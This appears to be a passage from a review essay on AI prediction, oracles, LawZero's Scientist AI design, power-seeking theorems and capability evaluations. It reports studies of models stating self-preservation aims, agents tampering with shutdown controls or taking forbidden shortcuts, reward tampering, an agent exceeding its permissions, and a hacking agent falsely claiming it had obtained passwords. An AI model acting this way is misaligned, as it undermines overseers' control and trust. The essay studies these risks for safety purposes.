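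A forecast of 2% would then be accurate, and so would a forecast of 98%. The average cost of the 2% forecast under the log score is

0.02 × log₂(1/0.02) + 0.98 × log₂(1/0.98) ≈ 0.14 bits.

The 98% forecast incurs the same penalty, because the two terms swap places. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either forecast, though publishing one of them almost always ruins the bank. An auditor who compared either forecast with the results at many such banks would find nothing wrong.

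Suppose the bank is slightly weaker, and fails 10% of the time even when depositors are calm. The average penalty for an accurate low forecast is then 0.47 bits, while for an accurate high one it is still 0.14. A system that published whichever forecast would earn the best score would therefore predict that the bank would fail. It could do this without any goal concerning banks, because it scores better in whichever world is easier to predict. Sometimes that is also the better world, and if calm depositors meant a 2% chance of failure and panic a 90% chance, the same system would publish the reassuring forecast.

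Abram Demski's 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a company whose all-purpose prediction machine might learn to make its own forecasts come true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test for this. Researchers would tell a model that they will try to do whatever it says, then ask what experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They would then repeat the question but tell the model that they will ignore its answer. If the model named simpler experiments when told that they would follow its answer, it might be steering toward a future that is easy to predict.

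The log score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. This holds only when the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 and that most later work has kept it.

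Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens without the assumption. In their own bank example, the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast *p*:

chance of a run = *p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Three forecasts are accurate: 10%, 60% and 90%. A system that had to choose one by its log score would never choose 60%, because its average loss would be 0.97 bits, compared with 0.47 for either of the others.

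The predictor could do even better by exaggerating. In this example, a forecast of about 97% gets the best possible log score. It makes the true chance of a run about 94%, and the expected penalty is only 0.36 bits. Exaggerating helps because a small departure from the truth barely reduces accuracy but noticeably moves depositors towards a more predictable result. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a best-scoring forecast that isn't completely certain will almost never be honest.

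### Changing the score or hiding the forecast

One remedy is a better scoring rule. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, describes a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no questions, in a model that includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for such questions, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But the stakes then have to vary enormously with the probability. A human forecaster might gain or lose millions of dollars when the probability was near two thirds and only a few cents when it was near one half.

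With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this. In a simulation of 948 random situations with five outcomes each, the best-scoring forecasts under a common rule were an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

Even a rule that guaranteed honesty wouldn't ensure the bank's survival, since forecasts of 2% and 98% are both honest. Engineers could instead change how the system learns. They could publish a forecast, observe how often banks fail, and adjust the next forecast to match, ignoring the forecast's own effect on the failures. In the original example, if the first forecast were 30%, the failure rate would be 2%, and the forecast would move to 2% and stay there. If the first forecast were 70%, it would end at 98%. This process doesn't favour the more predictable world, and Oesterheld and colleagues regard it as safer. But the bank's survival then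 depends on an arbitrary starting forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed hiding some of the forecasts. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that can only answer questions. They imagined one that would do anything to escape human supervision, including manipulating its users through its answers, and looked for a way to make it useful anyway. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

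1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. Occasionally, at random, the machine hides the answer from everyone. The designers call this an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Otherwise the oracle's reward is zero and it shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong (2019) later noted in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the same idea works for a sequence predictor without any reward function.

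The drawback is that people usually read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6 without publicity, the network forecast 6 and the company made 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden forecasts but not for the public ones.

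A counterfactual oracle can also do harm without having any incentive to. Suppose a bank would have a 60% chance of failing if there were no forecast. The oracle would correctly forecast 60%, a newspaper would print it, and the resulting panic would raise the chance of failure to 98%.

For warnings, however, people want a forecast that ignores its own effect. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that when people ask about future risks, the best answers are ones that prove false because someone acted on them. A counterfactual oracle that forecast a flood would describe what would happen if nobody heard the warning.

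Other limits are practical. An automatic system has to be able to check the answer even though nobody has seen it. To find out whether a medical treatment works, for example, people would still have to test it after an erasure. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The same problem arises if several organisations run oracles separately, since an erasure at one doesn't hide the others' forecasts.

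Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of safe answers. If its designers trusted any message of up to five bits, it could pick one of 32 options. The short list limits the oracle's influence, but two such oracles could together send a ten-bit message that nobody had checked. The design also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, because naming the stock that will rise most may be enough to make it rise.

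*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that the safest oracle would be blind to every effect of its own predictions, but that such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default. It adds that nobody knows how to design training to make one more likely. LawZero's proposal is an attempt to design such training.

### How Scientist AI would work

LawZero aims to build a disinterested predictor, one whose training never rewards it for the effects its predictions have on the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the several parts of the design in detail.

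Before training, software sorts the data into facts and claims. A direct measurement, the output of a program or a proved theorem goes in as a fact. Everything else goes in as a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the record that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth is true, even though his claim is false. If the internet filled up with pages saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to generate that claim. Scientist AI would learn only that many people make it.

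The sorting is also meant to stop the system from absorbing human goals. People write to persuade, sell, flatter and threaten, and a model that learns to imitate them may learn to act as they do. LawZero wants its system to explain such writing instead. Whenever the data records that someone made a claim, the system has to consider that they may have made it because it is true. This is how it would learn about the many facts that nobody has measured directly.

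A network, the estimator, then learns to estimate the probability that any statement is true, given the data and a neutral starting point, such as a preference for simpler causal theories. This applies Solomonoff's approach to statements in ordinary language. Training starts from random settings rather than from an existing language model, which might already have picked up goals.

The most important requirement is consequence invariance, which means that the effects of a forecast can't influence training. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who has to predict the result of a match. The player could predict a defeat and then play badly to make the forecast come true. To remove this incentive, LawZero would keep the data unchanged once training begins. Engineers couldn't reward the system, or decide which version to keep, based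 on what happened after someone used its forecasts. They also couldn't reward it for how accurate it expected to be in future.

The system could still predict the effects of its forecasts, as it could the effects of anything else. Records of those effects could also enter the data for a later training run. Over several runs, this would resemble the repeated adjustment that took the bank forecast to 2% or 98%, depending on where it began. A harmful forecast could therefore still become established by accident.

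A second component, the generator, proposes hypotheses and lines of argument, and the estimator judges how likely each one is to be true. For example, the generator might sketch a proof, and the estimator might then assign the theorem a higher probability. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the generator to be neutral. It may produce a misleading argument, as a lawyer might, provided that the estimator evaluates it fairly. LawZero thus accepts that good thinking needs direction, but assigns the directing to a component that nobody has to trust.

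Finally, ordinary software decides what to release. For the bank, it would query the estimator for the probability of failure if the newspaper published 2%, 98% or any other number. The estimate matches the published number only at 2% and 98%. The software would then choose between those two by an explicit rule. For example, a rule that picks the forecast with less predicted harm would publish 2%. Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest picking the forecast that commits least about the future, but 2% and 98% seem equally committal. They describe getting accurate answers to these what-if questions as an open problem.

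Under this scheme, the forecast still affects whether the bank survives, as any published forecast would. Someone or something must choose the forecast, and LawZero's design makes that choice through a rule that people can read and change, instead of leaving it to a network's training.

The same software includes a guardrail, which uses the estimator to compare the chance of a specified harm with and without releasing an answer. If releasing the answer would raise the odds of harm too much, the guardrail withholds it. In LawZero's example, someone asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The estimator gives a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the user gets no answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

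### The safety bound

LawZero published its formal safety argument in July 2026. It concerns the risk that training might accidentally produce a dangerous predictor, defined as one that would raise the odds of a specified serious harm by more than a set limit, even with the guardrail in place. The central result is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Among untrained networks with random settings that match the training target about equally well, some share would be dangerous. R is the largest such share at any level of accuracy, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion, but if C were a trillion, the bound would be 100% and would rule nothing out.

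The proof takes only a few lines, assuming C has a limit. The argument therefore depends on C and R being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove.

The paper argues that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming the users would require it to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 people. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice the errors might be far from independent, since a predictor that misclassified one kind of dangerous advice as harmless could repeat the mistake with every user.

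The argument depends even more on the assumption about C. Bengio compares a predictor that has a secret goal to someone who wins at Go by luck. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. But Go programs win regularly because training rewards winning. Good predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds them. The rarity of dangerous predictors is therefore reassuring only if training doesn't favor them.

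LawZero expects no such advantage because consequence invariance removes any direct reward for achieving something in the world. That is a good reason to expect C to be much smaller than under ordinary reinforcement learning, but it doesn't rule out an indirect advantage. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that good thinking involves pursuing goals, training for accuracy alone might favour networks that pursue goals, and some of those goals might extend beyond thinking. Bengio and colleagues reply that a network with a hidden goal would either reveal it in the explanations it relies on or have to keep making coordinated errors, which training penalises. They acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it never puts into words, so their reply is only a partial answer.

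Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors at the same level of accuracy, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

The paper also lists what it leaves out:

- people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- inputs designed to fool the system
- several predictors interacting
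- the safety of agents that use the predictor

It also assumes that the data contains enough information to recognise the relevant dangers, that nobody has chosen the data to produce a harmful result, and that an ideal predictor behind the same guardrail would be safe for as long as it is used. Someone also has to specify which harms to prevent, and the paper calls this a very difficult question.

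LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes from the argument that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is plausible for the choice between honest and deceptive forecasts. It is less convincing when Scientist AI is compared with systems that can run experiments, since Scientist AI gives up that source of accuracy to be safe.

So far the case rests on theory. The July paper reports no trained system, and gives requirements for sorting facts from claims but no finished method. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. When an audience member asked Bengio which part might be hardest, he mentioned the risk that statements could come to mean something different inside the system from what they mean to people. An estimator could then answer honestly, but to a different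 question from the one people meant to ask.

### Putting a predictor in a loop

Suppose LawZero succeeds and builds a powerful predictor with no goals. Anyone with access to it could turn it into an agent with a short program:

1. List the available actions.
2. For each one, ask the predictor how likely the goal would be if someone took that action.
3. Take the action with the highest probability.
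4. Observe the result and start again.

How well a predictor can be kept from steering depends on which questions it can answer. A Go program can choose good moves if it can forecast the eventual winner, but not if it can forecast only the next position. LawZero hopes for a system that could judge whether a new drug would work or a policy would cut emissions, and such a system would also be forecasting eventual results. The better a predictor is at such questions, the less anyone has to add to make it a capable agent.

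A user might not need the loop. Someone who asked for the most promising way to cure cancer could get a plan that involved building an ordinary AI agent, and then follow that plan.

LawZero accepts that a system can be an agent even if the predictor inside it isn't. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". They argue that the goal would then be in a program that people can inspect, rather than hidden among billions of parameters, and that the guardrail could check each action before the system took it. They would also use the predictor this way to check other developers' agents. LawZero says it is currently researching such extensions.

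This is a good reply to the worry about hidden goals, since whoever writes the loop knows what goal they gave it. But a known goal may still be bad, and even a harmless goal can give an agent reasons to gain power. The guardrail would have to detect each dangerous step, including steps that look harmless on their own. Bengio and colleagues note that many small risks, each acceptable by itself, could add up to a large one.

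Fornasiere and colleagues propose restricting and regulating access to the system to guard against deliberate misuse. The public could ask only about facts, not about what people or other agents would do. They couldn't ask, for example, what an expert chemist in their position would do to make LSD. Another copy of the system would screen out questions whose answers were likely to cause serious harm. All of these protections are in the software around the predictor, so someone who stole a copy of the network could run it without them.

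## Which notion tracks power-seeking?

People worry about systems that steer outcomes partly because such systems might seek power whatever their goals are. Bostrom argued informally that some means, such as acquiring resources, help with almost any goal. Turner and colleagues turned part of that argument into a theorem. The theorem is about control rather than prediction, because it describes agents that pursue their goals as well as possible.

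### Counting goals

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to permanent shutdown. The right door leads to a hall with three rooms, and the agent can settle in any of them. Each of these four end states has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent receives that reward at every step once it is there. The agent is patient, so it cares about its long-run average reward and not about how soon it arrives.

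The best plan is to go to the end state with the highest reward. Each end state is equally likely to be the best, and three of the four are rooms behind the right door, so that door is optimal three times in four. With 99 rooms, it would be optimal 99 times in 100. This result depends on the agent caring about later rewards. An agent that cared only about its next step would compare shutdown with the hall, and if the hall also had a random reward, each door would be optimal half the time.

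The theorem itself doesn't require independent rewards. If a set of rewards makes shutdown the best end state, swapping shutdown's reward with the first room's makes the right door optimal. No two arrangements that favour shutdown become the same arrangement after this swap, so at least as many arrangements of the same rewards favour the right door as the left. Four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, of which six put the highest reward at shutdown and 18 put it in a room.

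The swap works because the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one. The theorem's symmetry condition requires that, after certain pairs of states swap labels, every long-run pattern of behaviour available in the smaller branch is also available in the larger. It also requires that neither branch share states with the agent's remaining options. Shutdown often meets the condition because it is a single state with no way out, and it can swap labels with any other state where the agent could stay. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

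The theorem describes where patient agents tend to end up, but it doesn't imply that they always take the route with the most POWER (how well an optimal agent could do from a state, averaged over many goals). Turner and colleagues give a counterexample that is like a choice of roads. Suppose three towns are equally likely to be the best place to live. A junction has roads to all three, and a shortcut leads straight to two of them. The junction has a POWER of 3/4 and the shortcut 2/3, but the shortcut is the better route two times in three, because going to either of its towns through the junction would be a detour.

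### Agents that are not optimal

No real agent is optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward for each outcome, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

In their version of Pac-Man, the player can run into the ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If the ghost is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a player who maximises reward chooses the ghost. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's or the apple's makes the player survive. In general, suppose every setting that leads to shutdown has *n* partners that lead elsewhere, and no two settings share a partner. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead elsewhere as lead to shutdown. For the agent with two doors,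 *n* is three.

Many ways of choosing meet this condition, including trying each option and then repeating the best, but always making the same choice does not. An agent that picks one of the four end states at random, ignoring its settings, also meets it and goes through the right door 75% of the time, though nobody would say this agent wants power. The theorem counts how many settings lead to each branch, but it doesn't show that a particular agent chooses actions because they bring influence.

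Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that better training methods produce more retargetable agents. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, a 2015 method, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items found elsewhere could not send it there. Go-Explore, a later method, can reach far more of the game, so different rewards could send it to many places. If this pattern holds generally, agents that are better at achieving goals will more often seek power, because they can act on goals that require it. This is the best theoretical reason to think that goal achievement tracks power-seeking, though the link still depends on which goals the agents have.

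### Whether real goals resemble random ones

Developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify good reward functions, and they say their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They suggest only that it may be hard to find reward functions that avoid bad forms of power-seeking.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by counting the ways its values could be rearranged. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more arrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make this person any more likely to have become a criminal. Upbringing and moral learning made some arrangements far more likely than others, and training might do the same for an AI system.

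He also imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, most reward functions favour entering it, so developers could make an agent safe by adding states to it. But if a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being shut down, the number of states isn't what matters. A defender could reply that the real world contains many more differences worth caring about than Dreamland does. That seems right, but it is a claim about what agents are likely to value, and counting states was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

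Turner has raised a different doubt, which he and Tadepalli cite in a footnote to their 2022 paper. He argues that capable reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce an agent that tries to maximise its reward. Rewards change a network during training, but don't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. If he is right, a theorem about reward functions doesn't apply directly to trained agents. Turner and Tadepalli still speculate that different rewards would give an agent different internal goals, which would make it retargetable.

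Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, agree that no trained model fully satisfies its objective, because its size, data and training time are limited. But they think this makes the danger worse. They argue that strong optimisation of autonomous systems favours whatever opens more routes to high performance, such as staying in operation, and that developers can't reliably specify an opposing pressure. The strength of this effect must depend on the tasks. A model rewarded for algebra answers gains nothing during training by avoiding shutdown, but a model that runs a business for a simulated year might benefit from it.

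### How much follows from not knowing the goal

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some means are useful for a wide range of goals but doesn't think power-seeking is one of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow grants that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but disempowering people could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A bias towards keeping options open is also weaker than a drive to make them as secure as possible. Gallow warns against defining power as the ability to achieve one's ends at no cost, because that would make power useful by definition.

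Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original claim. He describes a position by the lotteries it offers, where a lottery is a set of probabilities that an agent there could give to the possible outcomes. He considers an agent with random goals, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the extra lotteries expand its choices in every direction, it is practically certain to choose that position and would accept at least a small risk to get there.

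This supports some familiar examples. An agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and let things go as they would have if it had died, so survival rarely removes a lottery from its options. Free information doesn't remove any either, because the agent can ignore it.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents in all such cases. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each.

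| Agent's goal | Chance of success if it rules one out | Chance of success if it favours one |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome except one | 100% | 92% |
| One particular outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first position, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common can't say which position agents would tend to seek.

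The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It would attract agents with almost any goal, unless they already expected to do very well without it or trying to get it would set their goals back a lot. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument is more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI system that could dominate the world than of one that has many rivals of similar strength.

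He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, leaves open whether real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and concedes that gaining power needn't mean taking it from others. For example, if several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept anyone's suggestion, they all have complete power over the toppings. But he argues that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

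Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that influence is useful for many goals, and both think that making predictions about real systems requires knowing something about how training shapes those systems' values.

### Whether AIXI seeks empowerment

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues for a more direct link between intelligence and power-seeking. It claims that AIXI, the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, also maximises empowerment. Empowerment is the largest amount of information an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. If this claim were right, power-seeking would be part of ideal intelligence and not only a means to particular goals.

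Their argument uses Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. Its forecast of its next action is a policy, ζ, which it compares with the optimal policy, π\*. Over a series of steps, the central identity is

variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ D(π\* ‖ ζ).

D measures the gap between the two policies as the extra information needed to encode the optimal policy's actions using ζ's forecasts. It is zero when the policies match and positive otherwise. As Self-AIXI learns, D shrinks towards zero and the left side rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximises its empowerment and so tends towards states where it has many options.

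The conclusion doesn't follow. Variational empowerment is an estimate that can't exceed the true value, and closing the gap between them makes the estimate exact without increasing the empowerment itself. Suppose an agent is in a room where its empowerment is one bit and the estimate is 0.6 bits. Closing the gap raises the estimate to one bit, but the agent is still in the same room with the same options. Nothing in this process would move it to another room where its empowerment was five bits.

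AIXI would sometimes give up power instead. If the highest reward were in a sealed room where no action had any effect, AIXI would enter the room once it had learned this, and its empowerment would fall to zero. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI with a bad enough prior might do nothing. A learner that copied this policy perfectly would have no gap left, and would also do nothing.

The derivation has other problems. Hayashi and Takahashi define empowerment as a maximum over every way the agent could act, but then fix the way it acts as the optimal policy. The quantity they call empowerment then measures how much information the optimal agent's actions do carry, rather than the most they could carry, and is zero if the agent is certain what it will do. The convergence proof they cite shows only that Self-AIXI's expected reward catches up with the optimal policy's, which can happen without the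 policies matching if several actions are equally good. The original Self-AIXI objective doesn't include the gap; Hayashi and Takahashi added it, with an adjustable weight.

AIXI has no built-in bonus for empowerment, so it seeks influence only when it expects influence to bring reward.

### What a prediction score implies

A log score does not favor one future over another. A forecaster that correctly predicts a coup gets the same score whether it would help the plotters, stop them or do neither. LawZero's consequence-invariant training would also remove any reward for influencing events.

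The material a system learns to predict can still matter, because a model of human text has to capture the drives of the people who wrote it. It may write a convincing plea for a robot's life if asked to continue a story in which the robot is about to lose power. Researchers who tested language models in 2022 found that even models with only pretraining gave answers favouring self-preservation and similar aims, and that larger models did so more often. Further training on human feedback strengthened this tendency. These were statements rather than actions, but they suggest that a better predictor of human text may talk more like someone who wants power, while a better predictor of the weather would not.

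The post *power seeking agents will likely be developed* describes a pretrained model as a simulator, which continues text without trying to achieve anything. It argues that the usual reasons for seeking power therefore don't apply to pretraining, but that reinforcement learning on long tasks would turn models into agents that care about results.

The two kinds of model are not sharply separated, however. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's answer brought its reasoning performance close to that of a version trained with reinforcement learning. One such opening also made the base model more selective about which requests it refused. A base model may therefore show quite different tendencies depending on how its answer begins.

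### Comparing stages of training

To find out whether reinforcement learning adds a tendency to seek power, researchers can test the same model at successive stages of training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) did this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions from throughout its training. The developers first trained the model to imitate example answers, which is a form of prediction. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and code.

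They gave 16 versions the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from the 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. The tasks cover avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and other deception. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed such behaviour or reasoning that supported it.

| Stage of training | Answers that showed it | 95% interval |
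|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After learning from pairs | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell to less than half its starting level. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. Between the imitation stage and the final version, 13 tasks stopped producing such answers and three started. The rate also fell in a larger model with 32 billion parameters, from 35.5% to 22.4%. Differences in how harmful the prompts sounded didn't explain the pattern.

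These results count against the view that training for success always increases power-seeking, but they have serious limits. The study didn't include the raw base model, so the model it started from had already been trained to behave like an assistant. With only 76 tasks, one answer changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of answers on average and on only 55% at the peak. The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens. If later versions reasoned for longer, more of their answers might have ended before a decision appeared.

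More fundamentally, the rewards came from short problems in which influence over the world didn't help. The fall may show that training on mathematics makes a model focus more on giving correct answers. It is weak evidence about models trained to run companies or negotiate, because influence could affect the reward in those tasks.

Training on other tasks has produced worse behaviour. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in repeated games of the prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to betray the opponent, and then behaved more selfishly than the original model on different tasks, such as deciding how to share money. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* built four games with loopholes, including one that let a model tamper with its own reward, and found that models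 often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Selfishness and cheating aren't the same as power-seeking, but both experiments suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning depends heavily on what it rewards.

### Ability, opportunity and tendency

A model's statements on a benchmark are weaker evidence of a tendency than its actions. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on realistic office and computing tasks with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. In one task, an agent has to finish some analyses on a machine that is about to be shut down. It can request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. Other shortcuts include taking another team's budget and using a higher-priority account.

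The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. When the approved procedure couldn't succeed, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the matching runs where it could. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This pattern looks more like determination to finish a task than a general desire for influence, though an agent that disabled its shutdown controls would be dangerous with either motive.

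To keep the machine running by changing its controls, an agent needs the ability to work out how they operate and change them, the opportunity to reach them, and a tendency to do this rather than request an extension, which is the approved option. A test of prediction might show that the agent understands the controls, and a test of goal achievement might show that it can operate them. Its empowerment would reflect how much its access lets it change. An agent might score highly on all three and still request an extension, because they don't measure its tendency to choose one option over the other.

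Observing the tendency requires a situation where the agent could do either and its instructions make clear which it should do. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that earlier studies of AI systems resisting shutdown often gave ambiguous instructions, which may have caused much of the resistance. In their own study, two Gemini models took shortcuts in about 17% of their runs and the other eight models in about 2%, although all ten had the same tasks and tools. The study didn't compare training methods, and it can't show why the models differed.

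## Which notion tracks dangerous capability?

An AI system with no tendency to seek power can still do great harm. A person may use it to hurt others, or it may cause damage while carrying out an ordinary instruction. The ability that makes it dangerous depends largely on whether a person or the system takes the harmful actions.

### Three routes to harm

Accurate knowledge may be enough to make a system dangerous even if it only gives advice, because a person supplies the goal, the money and the physical work. In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who could use its model Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would give real help to someone with basic scientific training, so it released the model with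 stronger protections.

Someone with a plan must still be able to carry it out, however. The nonprofit Active Site tested how much such advice helps in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, it gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. Only 5.2% of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Newer models may help more, but the result suggests that advice is most dangerous when given to someone who can already carry it out.

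When the AI takes the actions itself, it needs to be able to achieve goals. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacking group, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. A few of the attacks succeeded. The agent sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An adviser's mistake may waste an afternoon of its user's time, but an agent that doesn't notice its own mistakes will base the rest of the attack on them.

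An agent can also overstep without a malicious user, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily do so more often. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

Persuasion needs both abilities, because a persuader has to predict what will move a particular listener and choose words that will do it. In a 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage over human debaters.

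Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the same year and found that training a model specifically to persuade could increase its persuasive effect by up to 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model's score on a test of factual accuracy could therefore fall as the model became more dangerous.

### What evaluators measure

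Knowledge tests are the easiest way to look for dangerous capability. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. Yet novices with AI models from the same period did no better at Active Site's laboratory tasks than novices without them. To find out how much a model's knowledge helps people, evaluators have to run trials like Active Site's, which take months.

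Evaluators test systems that act by themselves by giving them tasks and checking whether they complete them. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI takes, which is usually several times shorter.

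METR has skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs an AI agent on each task six times. It fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon will complete half-hour tasks 80% of the time and eight-hour tasks 20% of the time.

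Someone attacking a computer system might be satisfied with a 20% success rate. Ten attempts at that rate would give an 89% chance of at least one success if they were independent, but they are not. METR found that GPT-5, with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length and failed every time on another third, so trying again would help only with the rest.

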